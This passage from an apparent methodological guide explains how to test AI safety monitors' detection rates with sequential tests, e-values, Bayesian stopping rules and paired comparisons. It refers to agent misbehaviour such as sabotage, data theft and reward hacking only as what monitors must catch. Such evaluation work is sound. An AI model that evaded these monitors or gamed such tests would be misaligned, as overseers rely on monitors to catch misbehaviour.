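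The evaluator can therefore reject the 80% rate whenever the stake reaches 20, regardless of how often they check the results or why they stop. The earliest possible rejection comes after 26 catches in a row, one more than in Wald's test. The 46 flags in 50 runs give a stake of 14, which is too low to reject the 80% rate, although the fixed-size p-value was 0.018. For a monitor with a true rate of 90%, the stake takes about 82 runs on average to reach 20, compared with 72 runs for Wald's test.

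E-values also make it easy to continue someone else's test. If one team stops at an e-value of 5 and another team tests the monitor on new runs and gets 4, the combined e-value is their product, 20. The second team can choose to run its test because the first result looked promising. With ordinary p-values, that choice would be optional stopping.

The evaluator gives up the guarantee of a verdict. There is no lower limit at which the monitor fails, and with a badly chosen bet the stake may never grow enough for the monitor to pass. Betting on 90% loses in the long run if the true rate is below 85.5%, so a monitor that catches 84% of misbehaving runs will probably never pass, even though it catches more than 80%. The evaluator can avoid this by adjusting the bet. For any guess g at the detection rate, a catch multiplies the stake by g/0.8 and a miss by (1 − g)/0.2, and the multiplier still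 averages 1 at a true rate of 80%. The guess may use all earlier results, but the evaluator has to make it before seeing the next one.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that every interval contains the true rate. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate only if the sample size was chosen beforehand.

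To build a confidence sequence, the evaluator places a separate bet against every possible detection rate and keeps the rates whose stake has not reached 20. One simple version spreads the initial stake evenly over all alternative rates from 0% to 100%. After s flags in n runs, the e-value against a candidate rate r is then

$$E(r) = \frac{1}{(n+1)\,\Pr(s \text{ flags in } n \text{ runs} \mid r)}$$

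For 46 flags in 50 runs, the confidence sequence, which contains the rates with an e-value below 20, extends from 74% to 99%, while the exact fixed-size interval extends from 81% to 98%. For 320 flags in 400 runs, the confidence sequence is about plus or minus 7 points, and the fixed-size interval is about plus or minus 4. Narrowing the confidence sequence to plus or minus 4 points would take about three times as many runs.

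The intervals are wider partly because they must hold at every sample size at once. As an earlier section showed, a test with a constant cut-off is certain to reject the true rate eventually, so the cut-off must grow with the number of runs. The intervals are also wider because the evaluator doesn't know which alternative to bet on. With 46 flags in 50 runs, spreading the stake evenly over all possible rates gives an e-value of only 1.5 against a rate of 80%, compared with 14 for betting it all on 90%.

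Even a perfect guess would not remove the difference. Wasserman and colleagues compare their limit for twice the log of the likelihood ratio, 2 ln(1/α), with the usual limit from the chi-squared distribution. At the 5% level, the limits are 5.99 and 3.84. A result must therefore be 2.45 standard errors from the hypothesis, rather than the 1.96 an ordinary test requires, and reaching that distance takes 56% more runs.

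A confidence sequence is worthwhile when nobody can say in advance when the test will end. If the evaluator can commit to four looks at the data, a group-sequential test needs fewer samples.

### The one study that involves monitors

*E-valuator* applies these ideas to monitors, but it accumulates evidence over the steps of a single run, so its stopping rule determines when to halt the agent rather than when to stop collecting runs. The failures in its experiments are also wrong answers, not misbehaviour.

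*E-valuator* has to estimate the likelihood ratio from a few hundred past runs, so the game may not be fair and the simple limit of 1/α may allow too many false alarms. In the main comparison, a variant of this limit exceeded its target false alarm rate on two of the three datasets, though only slightly on HotPotQA (41% against a target of 40%). *E-valuator* therefore sets its threshold from benign runs, as described earlier. Schirmer and colleagues note that this threshold is less conservative than the exact one but has a weaker guarantee.

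An evaluator who tests a detection rate doesn't need to estimate the ratio, because each result is either a flag or a miss and the hypothesis gives the probability of each.

*E-valuator* also saved some computing. With a false-alarm target of 30% on a set of mathematical problems, it rejected wrong solutions after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. On the same problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy with 84% of the tokens, which is only slightly better than the 84% or so it would have kept by skipping 16% of the problems at random. The best result, on one dataset, was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

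### Detecting a change in behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting test to find out whether a model has changed since its last evaluation. The test gives the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores both answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier batches, bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. If the versions behave alike, no bet makes money on average, and the stake rarely reaches 20.

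Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three language models by fine-tuning and saved ten altered versions of each. For the Llama model, the test detected almost 80% of the versions closest to the original within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When the model had not changed, fewer than 5% of tests wrongly reported a change. But they repeated this check only 24 times per model, and one false report in 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%, so the mathematical proof is a better reason to trust the error rate.

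The study measures changes in models' behaviour and includes no monitors. But the test accepts any score between 0 and 1, so it could compare a monitor's scores on the same transcripts before and after an update to its prompt or serving software. A positive result would show that the scores had changed, but not whether the detection rate had gone up or down.

### Choosing test cases along the way

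E-values remain valid even if the evaluator chooses each case based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues use this property to search for a model's weaknesses. They test the hypothesis that the model performs at or above a minimum level on every group that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. If the hypothesis is true, betting that the model falls below that level on any of these groups makes no profit on average, so the evaluator can keep switching groups without raising the error rate.

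One test of the method used science questions and a model that had been made worse at chemistry in simulation. An auditor who already knew the weak group could prove the weakness with 15 to 25 questions, but auditors who had to find the group needed more. In another experiment, the model extracted facts about patients' lives from clinical notes, and its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories.

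Both experiments measure accuracy at a task. For a monitor, the groups could be types of misbehaviour, and the auditor would look for a type with a detection rate below 80%. The main drawback is that the results can't be used to estimate the average detection rate, because the auditor seeks out difficult cases.

Passing such an audit also takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid test can't usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance. In their experiments, auditors with a poor search strategy often passed models that had a weak group. These passes were still statistically correct, because a pass means only that this auditor would not find a weakness.

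When estimating an average, choosing the cases that seem most informative doesn't always help. Hsu and Shekhar used the records of older models to predict which benchmark questions would be most informative about a new model's accuracy. On some of their synthetic datasets, picking questions at random narrowed the confidence sequence faster. One reason is that a question with a small chance of selection needs a large weight when it is selected, so the evaluator has to bet cautiously. Another is that the predictions can be wrong. Their study used capability scores, but random selection is a sensible default for monitors too, particularly when there are few earlier monitors to learn from.

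### One interval or several

An evaluator may want a valid interval for each type of misbehaviour as well as for the overall detection rate. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calculates what this costs. Suppose there are J equally common types. A pooled design draws runs from the whole mixture and maintains a single confidence sequence. A stratified design maintains one for each type and averages them to get the overall interval. With the same total number of runs N, the ratio of the two widths is about

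$$\frac{\text{stratified width}}{\text{pooled width}} = \sqrt{J}\;\frac{r(\alpha/J)}{r(\alpha)}$$

where r is the factor that converts an error rate into a width. Each type has only N/J runs, which accounts for the √J. Each interval also has to be stricter, with an error rate of α/J, so that all of them hold together.

With four types of misbehaviour, the overall interval is at least twice as wide, and a stratified test needs at least four times as many runs to reach the same conclusion about the average. With 20 types, it needs at least 20 times as many. These figures compare two simple designs, and according to Hait, sharper ways of combining strata exist. Hait's evidence comes from simulations and recorded benchmark scores, again without monitors.

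The stratified design is still worth using if the decision depends on how well the monitor catches each type of misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 95% of data theft and 40% of sabotage catches 67.5% on average if the two are equally common, but a company worried about sabotage needs the 40% figure. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the average exceeds 80% should pool the runs and report the results by type without claiming a guarantee for each.

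### Estimates after an early stop

A valid sequential test controls the probability of a wrong verdict, but it doesn't remove the bias in the reported detection rate. When a monitor's true rate is 90%, the Pocock test above stops at the first look 25% of the time. Stopping there requires at least 47 flags in 50 runs, and the reported rate in these cases averages 95.2%. Over all tests, including those that continue, the average is 91.2%. The O'Brien–Fleming design is less affected because it can't stop so early. The reported rate for its earliest passes, at 100 runs, averages 93.3%.

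In 1986, John Whitehead proposed a correction that uses the stopping rule. The evaluator calculates the average rate the test would report for each possible true rate, then finds the true rate whose average matches the observed rate. A reported rate of 91.2% from this Pocock test would become 90%. The evaluator must know the stopping rule to make this correction, which is another reason to register the rule. A simpler alternative is to report the rate for the first 50 runs alone. That estimate is unbiased, since every test includes those runs, but it discards the later data.

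Confidence sequences need no adjustment, because they cover the true rate no matter when the test ends. The measured rate is still biased, however, so an evaluator should quote it only with its interval.

### Related runs and changing conditions

Simple sequential tests can fail badly when several runs come from the same task. In an extreme case, the monitor catches either every run of a task or none, and it catches 80% of tasks. The evaluator does ten runs of each task before moving to the next. The stake passes 20 after 26 catches in a row, which happens whenever the monitor catches all of the first three tasks. The probability of that is 51%, so the error rate is at least 51% instead of 5%.

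The remedy is to place one bet per task. If the monitor catches a share x of a task's runs, the evaluator multiplies the stake by

$$1 + 0.625\,(x - 0.8)$$

For a single run, this gives 1.125 for a catch and 0.5 for a miss, as before. For ten runs of one task, it still gives at most 1.125, whereas the faulty method gave 3.25. The bet is fair as long as the tasks are a random sample and the average catch rate across them is 80%. The evaluator can place larger bets when x varies little between tasks, but the test will still need dozens of tasks.

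The tasks also need to be in random order, because a sequential test that begins with the easy ones may stop before it reaches the hard ones. Pilditch warns that a model that changes during the evaluation can also undermine the stopping decision. A test that runs for weeks should therefore use fixed versions of the agent and the monitor.

Like a fixed-size test, a sequential test gives a result that covers only the conditions it included. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) examine a related problem in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, where a classifier trained on old data supplies the bets on new data. They prove that the error rate still holds if the new data differ from the old within a limit that depends on how well the classifier separates the cases. Stopping early also narrows the range of conditions, since a test that passes a monitor after 26 runs has covered at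 most 26 tasks.

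## Stopping once the estimate is precise enough

Many evaluators want to estimate a monitor's detection rate and have no particular claim to test. They can use precision-based stopping, which means collecting runs until the interval around the estimate is narrower than a width chosen beforehand. A high or low early estimate is not in itself a reason to stop.

Suppose an evaluator checks after every misbehaving run and stops when the 95% Wilson interval is narrower than 10 percentage points.

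| Measured detection rate | Runs before the test stops |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 380 |
| 80% | about 245 |
| 95% | about 83 |
| 100% | 35 |

In the earlier example, the evaluator checked the measured rate every ten runs and stopped once it reached 90%. A monitor with a true rate of 80% passed 43% of the time. Under the width rule, the same monitor ends with a measured rate of 90% or more in well under 1% of tests, because the test can't end at a rate that high until the monitor has averaged it over 35 to 141 runs.

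The width rule does bias the reported rate slightly upward. As the table shows, the interval shrinks faster when the measured rate is close to 100%, so the test stops a little sooner when the monitor happens to score above its true rate. For a true rate of 80%, this raises the average reported rate by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, which is small next to the standard error of 2.6 points. The effect is larger for very good monitors. A monitor with a true rate of 95% has a 17% chance of flagging all of its first 35 runs, in which case the test stops and the evaluator reports 100%. The interval then starts at 90%, so it still contains the true rate.

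An evaluator who wants a guarantee can apply the width rule to a confidence sequence, but this requires a larger sample. *CELEUS* (2026) took a similar approach to language-model evaluations, stopping when intervals built from e-values reached a width of 5 points. On every dataset, fewer than 5% of the final intervals missed the true value.

### The optstop package

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released optstop, an open-source package for precision-based stopping. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that evaluators usually run every item in a benchmark the same number of times, so they keep running items after the estimates are precise and may run out of budget before they have precise estimates for the harder cases.

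The optstop package uses credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. A 97% credible interval, the default, contains the true rate with 97% probability, given the data and a prior (a distribution of what was plausible before the test). The evaluator sets one maximum width for single items and another for groups of items, typically all the items on which one model attempts one task. The package stops repeating an item once that item's interval is narrow enough, and skips the rest of a group once the group's interval is narrow enough. Only the group rule matters in a monitor test with one run per task, because there are no repetitions to skip.

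For pass-or-fail results, the group estimate comes from a hierarchical model. Let θ_i be the success rate on item i. Then

$$\ln\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i} = \mu + \sigma z_i$$

where μ is the general level of the group, σ measures how much items differ and z_i is a draw from the standard normal distribution. Because all items share μ and σ, the model pulls the estimate for an item with few runs towards the rest of the group. The group's rate is the average of the θ_i, and the test stops when the ends of its credible interval, θ_L and θ_U, satisfy

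$$\theta_U - \theta_L < \delta$$

With δ at 0.05, the estimate is precise to about plus or minus 2.5 points.

Some groups would need an impractical number of runs to reach that width. The package therefore has a fallback, which fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the slope is close to zero. More runs would still narrow the interval after that point, although halving it would take roughly four times as many, so AISI goes too far in describing it as the point where more data would add nothing. The interval may still be wide when a test ends this way, so the report needs to give the final width and the reason for stopping. Pilditch, who wrote the paper on optstop, tested the fallback only with a slope tolerance 100 times looser than the default, so its behaviour at the default setting is unknown.

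Both rules assume that the results within a group are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The items must also come in random order. Suppose a test has 500 blatant acts, of which the monitor catches 98%, followed by 500 subtle ones, of which it catches 62%. The true average is 80%, but without shuffling the test stops after about 200 runs, when the interval is 5 points wide, and gives an estimate of 98%. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, can shuffle the items but doesn't do so by default. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the software's documentation, the log lists every skipped run, with an optional reason, so an outsider can check how a test ended.

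### Nine settings, none of them a monitor test

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which covered three types of score, each at low, middling and high performance. The three pass-or-fail settings used benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, with success rates of about 5%, 50% and 83%. The other six used WritingBench, a writing benchmark, and Pilditch varied the quality of the answers by limiting their length. Each setting had about 200 items repeated ten times, or about 2,000 runs. Pilditch completed every run and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so the shortened and full results came from the same data.

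| Type of score | Runs removed | Average deviation from the full result (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59% to 84% | 0.006 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 57% to 92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93% to 97% | 0.011 |

Across all nine settings, optstop would have removed 57% to 97% of the runs with an average deviation of 0.006, which is a good result for benchmarks with many repetitions. But none of the settings involved a monitor, and there are several reasons to expect smaller savings in a monitor test.

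A monitor either flags a run or doesn't, so its detection rate belongs in the first row of the table. Pilditch advises evaluators to prefer continuous scores where possible, because these require fewer runs. Monitors produce such scores, but the average score is not the detection rate. If every misbehaving run scores 55 and the threshold for flagging is 60, the average is close to the threshold but the detection rate is zero.

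Stopping early also saves fewer runs in monitor tests. At a detection rate of 80%, a 97% interval 5 points wide requires about 1,200 independent misbehaving runs. A width of 15 points is a more realistic target and requires about 134.

The intervals may also be too narrow for evaluating monitors. In a separate simulation of 675 tests, each with 20, 50 or 100 items and ten answers per item, Pilditch found that nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The size of each test was fixed, so early stopping did not cause this. The probable cause is that the intervals describe the average rate on the items in the test, while the true rate in the simulation is the average over all the items that could have been in it. In this simulation, the choice of items and the randomness of the answers contribute equally to the variance. An interval that accounts only for the randomness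 of the answers is therefore too narrow by a factor of √2, which reduces its coverage from 94% to about 82%, close to what Pilditch observed.

This would also explain why testing on the science benchmark could stop after 815 answers. With a success rate near 50%, 815 independent answers give a 97% interval of plus or minus 3.8 points, not 2.5. But a model tends to get the same question right or wrong every time, so the same number of answers gives a more precise estimate of its average on those particular questions.

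That average may be enough for a fixed benchmark. But a company that deploys a monitor wants to know how well the monitor will do on new tasks, so the interval must also include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### Rare misses and rare false alarms

A test that stops early can miss rare events. AISI mostly measures capabilities, where the rare event is a success, such as a model completing a dangerous task once in 200 attempts. To guard against this, when measured performance is below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so a limit of 5 points effectively becomes 1 point. It also makes the fallback five times stricter.

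The safeguard has no counterpart near 100%. Pilditch reasons that rare failures matter less when a model can clearly do a task. That makes sense for capabilities, but a monitor's rare failures matter even when it catches almost every misbehaving run. If the evaluator scores each catch as a success, a monitor that catches 99.5% of misbehaving runs is far above the 1% threshold, so the test stops once the interval narrows to the ordinary width.

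To fix this, the evaluator scores misses as successes. The same monitor then has a measured rate of 0.5%, which activates the safeguard. Subtracting the final estimate from 100% gives the detection rate.

In a simpler model where all miss rates are equally plausible before testing, the 97% interval for the miss rate becomes narrower than 5 percentage points after 68 runs with no misses, and narrower than 1 point after 348. A monitor that misses 2% of misbehaving runs has a 25% chance of missing none in 68 runs, but only about a 0.1% chance of missing none in 348.

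Pilditch tested the safeguard on simulated data in which the event occurred in 0.65% of runs. Without the safeguard, the test stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, the test stopped after 910 runs with an estimate of 0.8%. If the event were a miss, the estimated detection rates would be 97.3% and 99.2%, compared with a true rate of 99.35%.

But Pilditch had raised the safeguard's threshold from the default of 1% to 10% for this experiment. If optstop compares the threshold with the estimate of 2.7%, the default setting would not have triggered the safeguard, and the test would still have stopped after 120 runs. An evaluator who expects a miss rate around 1% should therefore raise the threshold and try the settings on simulated data before the real test.

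False alarms need no recoding if the evaluator counts alarms on benign runs, because they are then already the scored event. They are still a harder case, because an interval 5 points wide is useless for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An interval from 0% to 4.9% would satisfy the rule, but for a company with 100,000 benign runs a day, that means anywhere from 0 to 4,900 false alarms a day. The safeguard narrows the range to about 1,000, which is still ten times the true figure of 100.

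Setting a smaller width in optstop doesn't solve the problem. For numerical stability, its group model limits each item's rate to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it cannot represent a rate of 0.1%. With another model, a 97% interval from about 0.05% to 0.15% would take about 19,000 benign runs. For rare events it is easier to stop at a set number of false alarms, as the earlier design does with misses, because this fixes the precision relative to the rate.

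### Does the stopping rule matter at all?

Pilditch justifies optstop partly by the stopping rule principle, according to which a Bayesian conclusion is valid whatever rule ended the data collection. If that is right, much of the concern about optional stopping is misplaced. The argument has two premises:

1. Results are evidence about a detection rate only through the likelihood, which is the probability of those results at each possible rate. If two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, the evidence is the same.
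2. A stopping rule that depends only on the results so far changes the likelihood by a constant factor at most.

It follows that the stopping rule makes no difference to the evidence.

The second premise is simple mathematics. The probability of a particular series of catches and misses is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Whatever the detection rate, the stopping rule multiplies that product by 1 if the test would stop after that series and by 0 if it wouldn't.

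The first premise, the likelihood principle, is the controversial one. In 1962, the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived it from two more widely accepted principles. One is that a summary that keeps all the information about the rate is as good as the full data, and the other is that only the experiment actually performed matters. Bayesians can derive the likelihood principle more directly. Lindley (2000) argues in *The philosophy of statistics* that statistical inference rests on probability alone. If so, uncertainty about a rate has to follow Bayes' theorem, in which the data appear only as the likelihood.

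The classic illustration is a coin-tossing example associated with Lindley and Phillips (1976) and their paper *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*. Recast for monitors, it concerns a monitor that catches 9 misbehaving runs and misses 3, with the last run a miss. The evaluator wants to know whether its detection rate is above 50%. One possibility is that the evaluator planned 12 runs. Another is that the evaluator planned to stop at the third miss. The likelihoods at a detection rate θ are

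$$\underbrace{220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3}_{\text{12 runs planned}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3}_{\text{stop at third miss}}$$

Three misses can fall among 12 runs in 220 ways. If the test ends at the third miss, the last run must be a miss, and the other two can fall among the first 11 runs in 55 ways. Neither count depends on θ.

The p-values do differ. If 12 runs were planned, the results at least as favourable as this one are those with three misses or fewer in 12 runs:

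$$p = \frac{1 + 12 + 66 + 220}{2^{12}} = 0.073$$

If the test was to stop at the third miss, they are those in which the third miss comes at run 12 or later, which means at most two misses in the first 11 runs:

$$p = \frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2^{11}} = 0.033$$

The result from the same 12 transcripts is significant at the 5% level under one plan but not the other. *The likelihood principle*, a textbook chapter that works through the example, points out that a Bayesian gets the same answer under both. If all detection rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the rate is above 50% is 95.4% after seeing the transcripts.

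A Bayesian would find the p-values absurd because they depend on results that never occurred and on what the evaluator would have done in response. If nobody knew the evaluator's plan for stopping, nobody could calculate a p-value, even with all the transcripts available.

### Error rates and priors

Frequentists reject the first premise. They want a method that seldom passes bad monitors, and how often a method passes them depends on when the evaluator stops. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* argues that, for a frequentist, leaving out the stopping rule is no better than making up data. It also explains why the stopping rule doesn't affect the Bayes factor, which measures how far the data shift the odds between two hypotheses. The rule can make certain results more common, but it does so under both hypotheses.

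Suppose an evaluator considers all detection rates equally plausible before testing and passes a monitor as soon as there is at least a 95% probability that its rate is above 80%. The earliest a monitor can pass is after 13 runs, if it flags all 13. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 80% has a 5.5% chance of doing this and a 14% chance of passing within 50 runs. If the evaluator keeps testing without a limit, the monitor is certain to pass eventually.

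A Bayesian would reply that the 95% describes the whole group of monitors that pass, not monitors whose rate is exactly 80%. If monitors' true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, at least 95% of those that pass have a rate above 80%, however often the evaluator checks the results. In a debate reproduced in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the statistician David Cox observed that the Bayesian argument is unaffected by the stopping rule because it answers a somewhat different question from the usual one.

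Which question matters depends on who is testing and why. A developer who tunes monitors until they seem just good enough may produce many with true rates slightly below 80%. The assumption that true rates are evenly spread is then wrong, and more than 5% of the monitors that pass will be bad. A regulator dealing with such developers has good reason to insist on a limit that holds for every monitor with a true rate below 80%.

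The Bayesian answer also depends on the prior. In the example with 9 catches and 3 misses, a sceptic might start with a prior equivalent to having seen nine catches and nine misses. The probability that the catch rate is above 50% is then 86% instead of 95.4%. Bayesians reply that p-values also depend on choices, such as which results count as more extreme, and that a prior is at least stated openly. It is reasonable to report the result under several priors as a precaution.

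That precaution becomes more important when the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) examines default priors, which researchers use for convenience rather than to describe anyone's beliefs. The paper starts from a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The odds remained accurate under this rule, since among experiments with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as its rival.

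But Rouder drew the size of each true effect from the prior, while De Heide and Grünwald fixed it at one plausible value. The odds were still roughly right when the number of observations was fixed, but with optional stopping, the odds were too high on average in experiments that stopped early. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that optional stopping makes Bayesian results more sensitive to the choice of prior, even for someone who believes the prior.

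The argument fails for some default priors because they depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice for yes-or-no results, has a different form when the evaluator plans to stop at the third miss than when the number of runs is fixed. For 9 catches and 3 misses, it gives a posterior mean detection rate of 73% if 12 runs were planned and 76% if the test was to stop at the third miss.

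A strict Bayesian would answer that Jeffreys' prior is not a real prior, since hardly anyone believes it. It makes rates within one point of 0% or 100% about ten times as probable as rates within one point of 50%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use it whether they would accept a bet on those terms, and most declined. This reply preserves the principle but protects only evaluators whose priors express what they believe.

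The principle also covers only part of optstop. As Pilditch acknowledges, it does not strictly apply at the item level, because the prior there depends on the results already observed. That prior's influence fades as results accumulate. The group-level prior is fixed in advance, but by default it is centred on a success rate of 50% and puts about 95% of its weight between 5% and 95%. This is a poor fit for a monitor that has already done well in a pilot. An evaluator can move the centre, and should do so before the test starts.

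The two sides need not always disagree. De Heide and Grünwald note that a Bayes factor against a single exact rate controls the frequentist error rate even with optional stopping. The previous section's bet against a rate of 80%, which rejects that rate when the stake reaches 20, is such a Bayes factor. For 9 catches and 3 misses, with all alternative rates equally plausible, the Bayes factor against 50% is only 1.4 under either stopping rule. That is far too weak to reject 50%, although one of the two p-values was significant.

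## Setting the stopping rule when comparing two monitors

Companies often have to choose between two monitors, for example when they already use monitor B and a developer offers monitor A as a replacement. The stopping rule then depends on the difference between the two detection rates. Evaluators can measure this difference with fewer runs if both monitors score the same runs.

### What the comparison has to hold equal

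Researchers who test attacks on language models face a similar problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for meaningfully comparing two attack success rates, the shares of attacks that get a model to misbehave. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity). A larger sample does not help if either condition fails.

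Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. But the new attack had 392 tries at each harmful request, while the older one had only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

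The same mistake is easy to make with run horizons. As an earlier section showed, monitor A could look much better than an identical monitor B just because A's runs were longer. A monitor that scores every step also has more chances to raise an alarm than one that reads the finished transcript once, so comparing them is fair only if both have the same false-alarm rate over a whole run.

A comparison of two monitors can be worthless if their false-alarm rates differ. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared the accuracy of safety classifiers. On one dataset, Mamba and PromptGuard did not differ significantly (p = 0.076), even though PromptGuard flagged all 100 benign texts and Mamba flagged 42. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which comes from the developer of a competing classifier, reports that PromptGuard-2 had a higher detection rate than Semalith on 14 benchmarks but flagged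 96% of benign agent content, compared with 0.5% for Semalith.

Using the same threshold for both monitors doesn't solve this, because a score of 60 may mean different things coming from different monitors. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares monitors for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task) and applies the same threshold to all of them. Some monitors, such as GPT-5 Nano, gave benign responses much higher scores than others did.

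Both monitors also need to be tested on the same benign runs. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a probe caught 83% of hacking runs and a language-model judge caught 71%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. The probe's result came from 690 transcripts, but the judge's came from 442. The paper excluded the other 248, in which the agent was told to hack but refused, from the judge's result because the judge gave them a median suspicion score of 0.94. Including them would have raised the judge's threshold and lowered its detection rate. They could have moved the probe's threshold either way. The 12-point gap therefore partly reflects the choice of benign runs.

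Neither monitor's alarm should end a run, because the other monitor would then not be tested on the rest of it. Replaying stored transcripts avoids this, as *hacktrace* (2026) does for monitors of coding agents. Refusals and unreadable outputs need the same rule for both monitors, preferably the one the deployed system would use. The transcript format may not need to be the same for both. *RH-Detect* found that removing the reasoning from transcripts improved a small judge but neither of two larger ones, so it is reasonable to give each monitor the format it will have in deployment.

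Label errors can also favour one monitor. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable models, but whose labels give attack success rates of 60% and 46% because its errors run in different directions. Scoring the same transcripts with both monitors removes most of this problem, since both are then compared against the same labels. The problem remains if the labels come from a language model closely related to one of the monitors, because the two may make the same mistakes.

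### Counting only the disagreements

Suppose an evaluator scores 200 misbehaving runs with both monitors, each with a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| A misses | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

A detects 85% of the runs and B detects 77%. Both monitors flag 140 of the runs and both miss 16, so only the other 44 help to decide which monitor is better. These are the discordant pairs, the runs that one monitor flags and the other misses. If the monitors were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to be a run that only A flags or one that only B flags.

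The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. Let b be the number of runs that only A flags and c the number that only B flags. Then

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{30-14}{\sqrt{44}} \approx 2.41$$

which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.016. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 200 runs would get 0.04. The unpaired test is weaker because it allows for the chance that one monitor happened to get easier runs, which can't happen here. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers on the same data for this reason.

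The test has several versions. The exact binomial version gives a p-value of 0.023 for this example, and a version with a continuity correction, which allows for counts being whole numbers, gives 0.024. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the corrected one otherwise. The choice of version occasionally determines whether a difference is statistically significant. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two language models on a benchmark of 10,042 questions and got a p-value of 0.049 without the correction and 0.054 with the exact version. The plan should therefore name the version in advance.

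An exact paired test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because even a split of five to nothing has a p-value of 0.0625. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared automatic and human judges on sets of at most eight audio clips. Unpaired intervals showed seven significant differences, but only two remained significant under the exact paired test, and both were splits of eight to nothing.

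The p-value depends on how many runs both monitors caught, as well as on their detection rates. If A had caught all 154 of B's runs and 16 more, the rates would still be 85% and 77%, but the p-value would be 0.00006. If the monitors had overlapped as little as possible, with A alone catching 46 runs and B alone catching 30, it would be 0.07.

The table also shows that B caught 14 runs that A missed, so the company would miss these if it switched to A. Using both monitors together would have caught 184 of the 200 runs, or 92%. But the combined false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%, so a fair test of the combination would need higher thresholds.

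To plan a paired comparison, the evaluator needs the share of runs d that will be discordant and the difference δ that the test should detect:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

When both monitors score the same runs and disagree on 22% of them, as here, a two-sided 5% test needs 262 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points. Testing each monitor on a separate set would take 374 runs per monitor. Using the same runs reduces the number needed by more when the monitors tend to catch the same ones. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons of language models, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

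Several common calculators give the size of each group for an unpaired test. Kotawala also warns against adjusting that number for pairing by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two sets of results. This adjustment looks right but gives only about half the required sample, 515 instead of 1,028 in Kotawala's example.

### The same comparison as a bet

The p-value of 0.016 assumes a fixed size of 200 runs. An evaluator who wants to check after every run can bet on the discordant pairs instead, much like the earlier bet against a rate of 80%. At each discordant pair, the evaluator bets 40% of the stake on A, so it is multiplied by 1.4 if only A flags the run and by 0.6 if only B does. If the monitors are equally good, the bet is fair and the stake is an e-value. After all 200 runs, an initial stake of 1 has become

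$$1.4^{30} \times 0.6^{14} \approx 19$$

The limit for a 5% error rate is 20, so this evaluator can't yet conclude that A is better. The bet was a good one, since even the best fixed bet in hindsight, 36%, would have reached only 19.6. The total falls short because the test lets the evaluator stop at any time. The shortfall is larger than it looks, because this bet tests only whether A is better and so should be compared with the one-sided p-value, which is 0.008. To allow for either winner, the evaluator would put half the initial stake on each monitor, and the total would end at about 9.5.

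The order of the results matters if the evaluator checks every time. If the last discordant pair had gone to B, the stake would have been 31.6 just before that pair, and the test would already have ended in A's favour.

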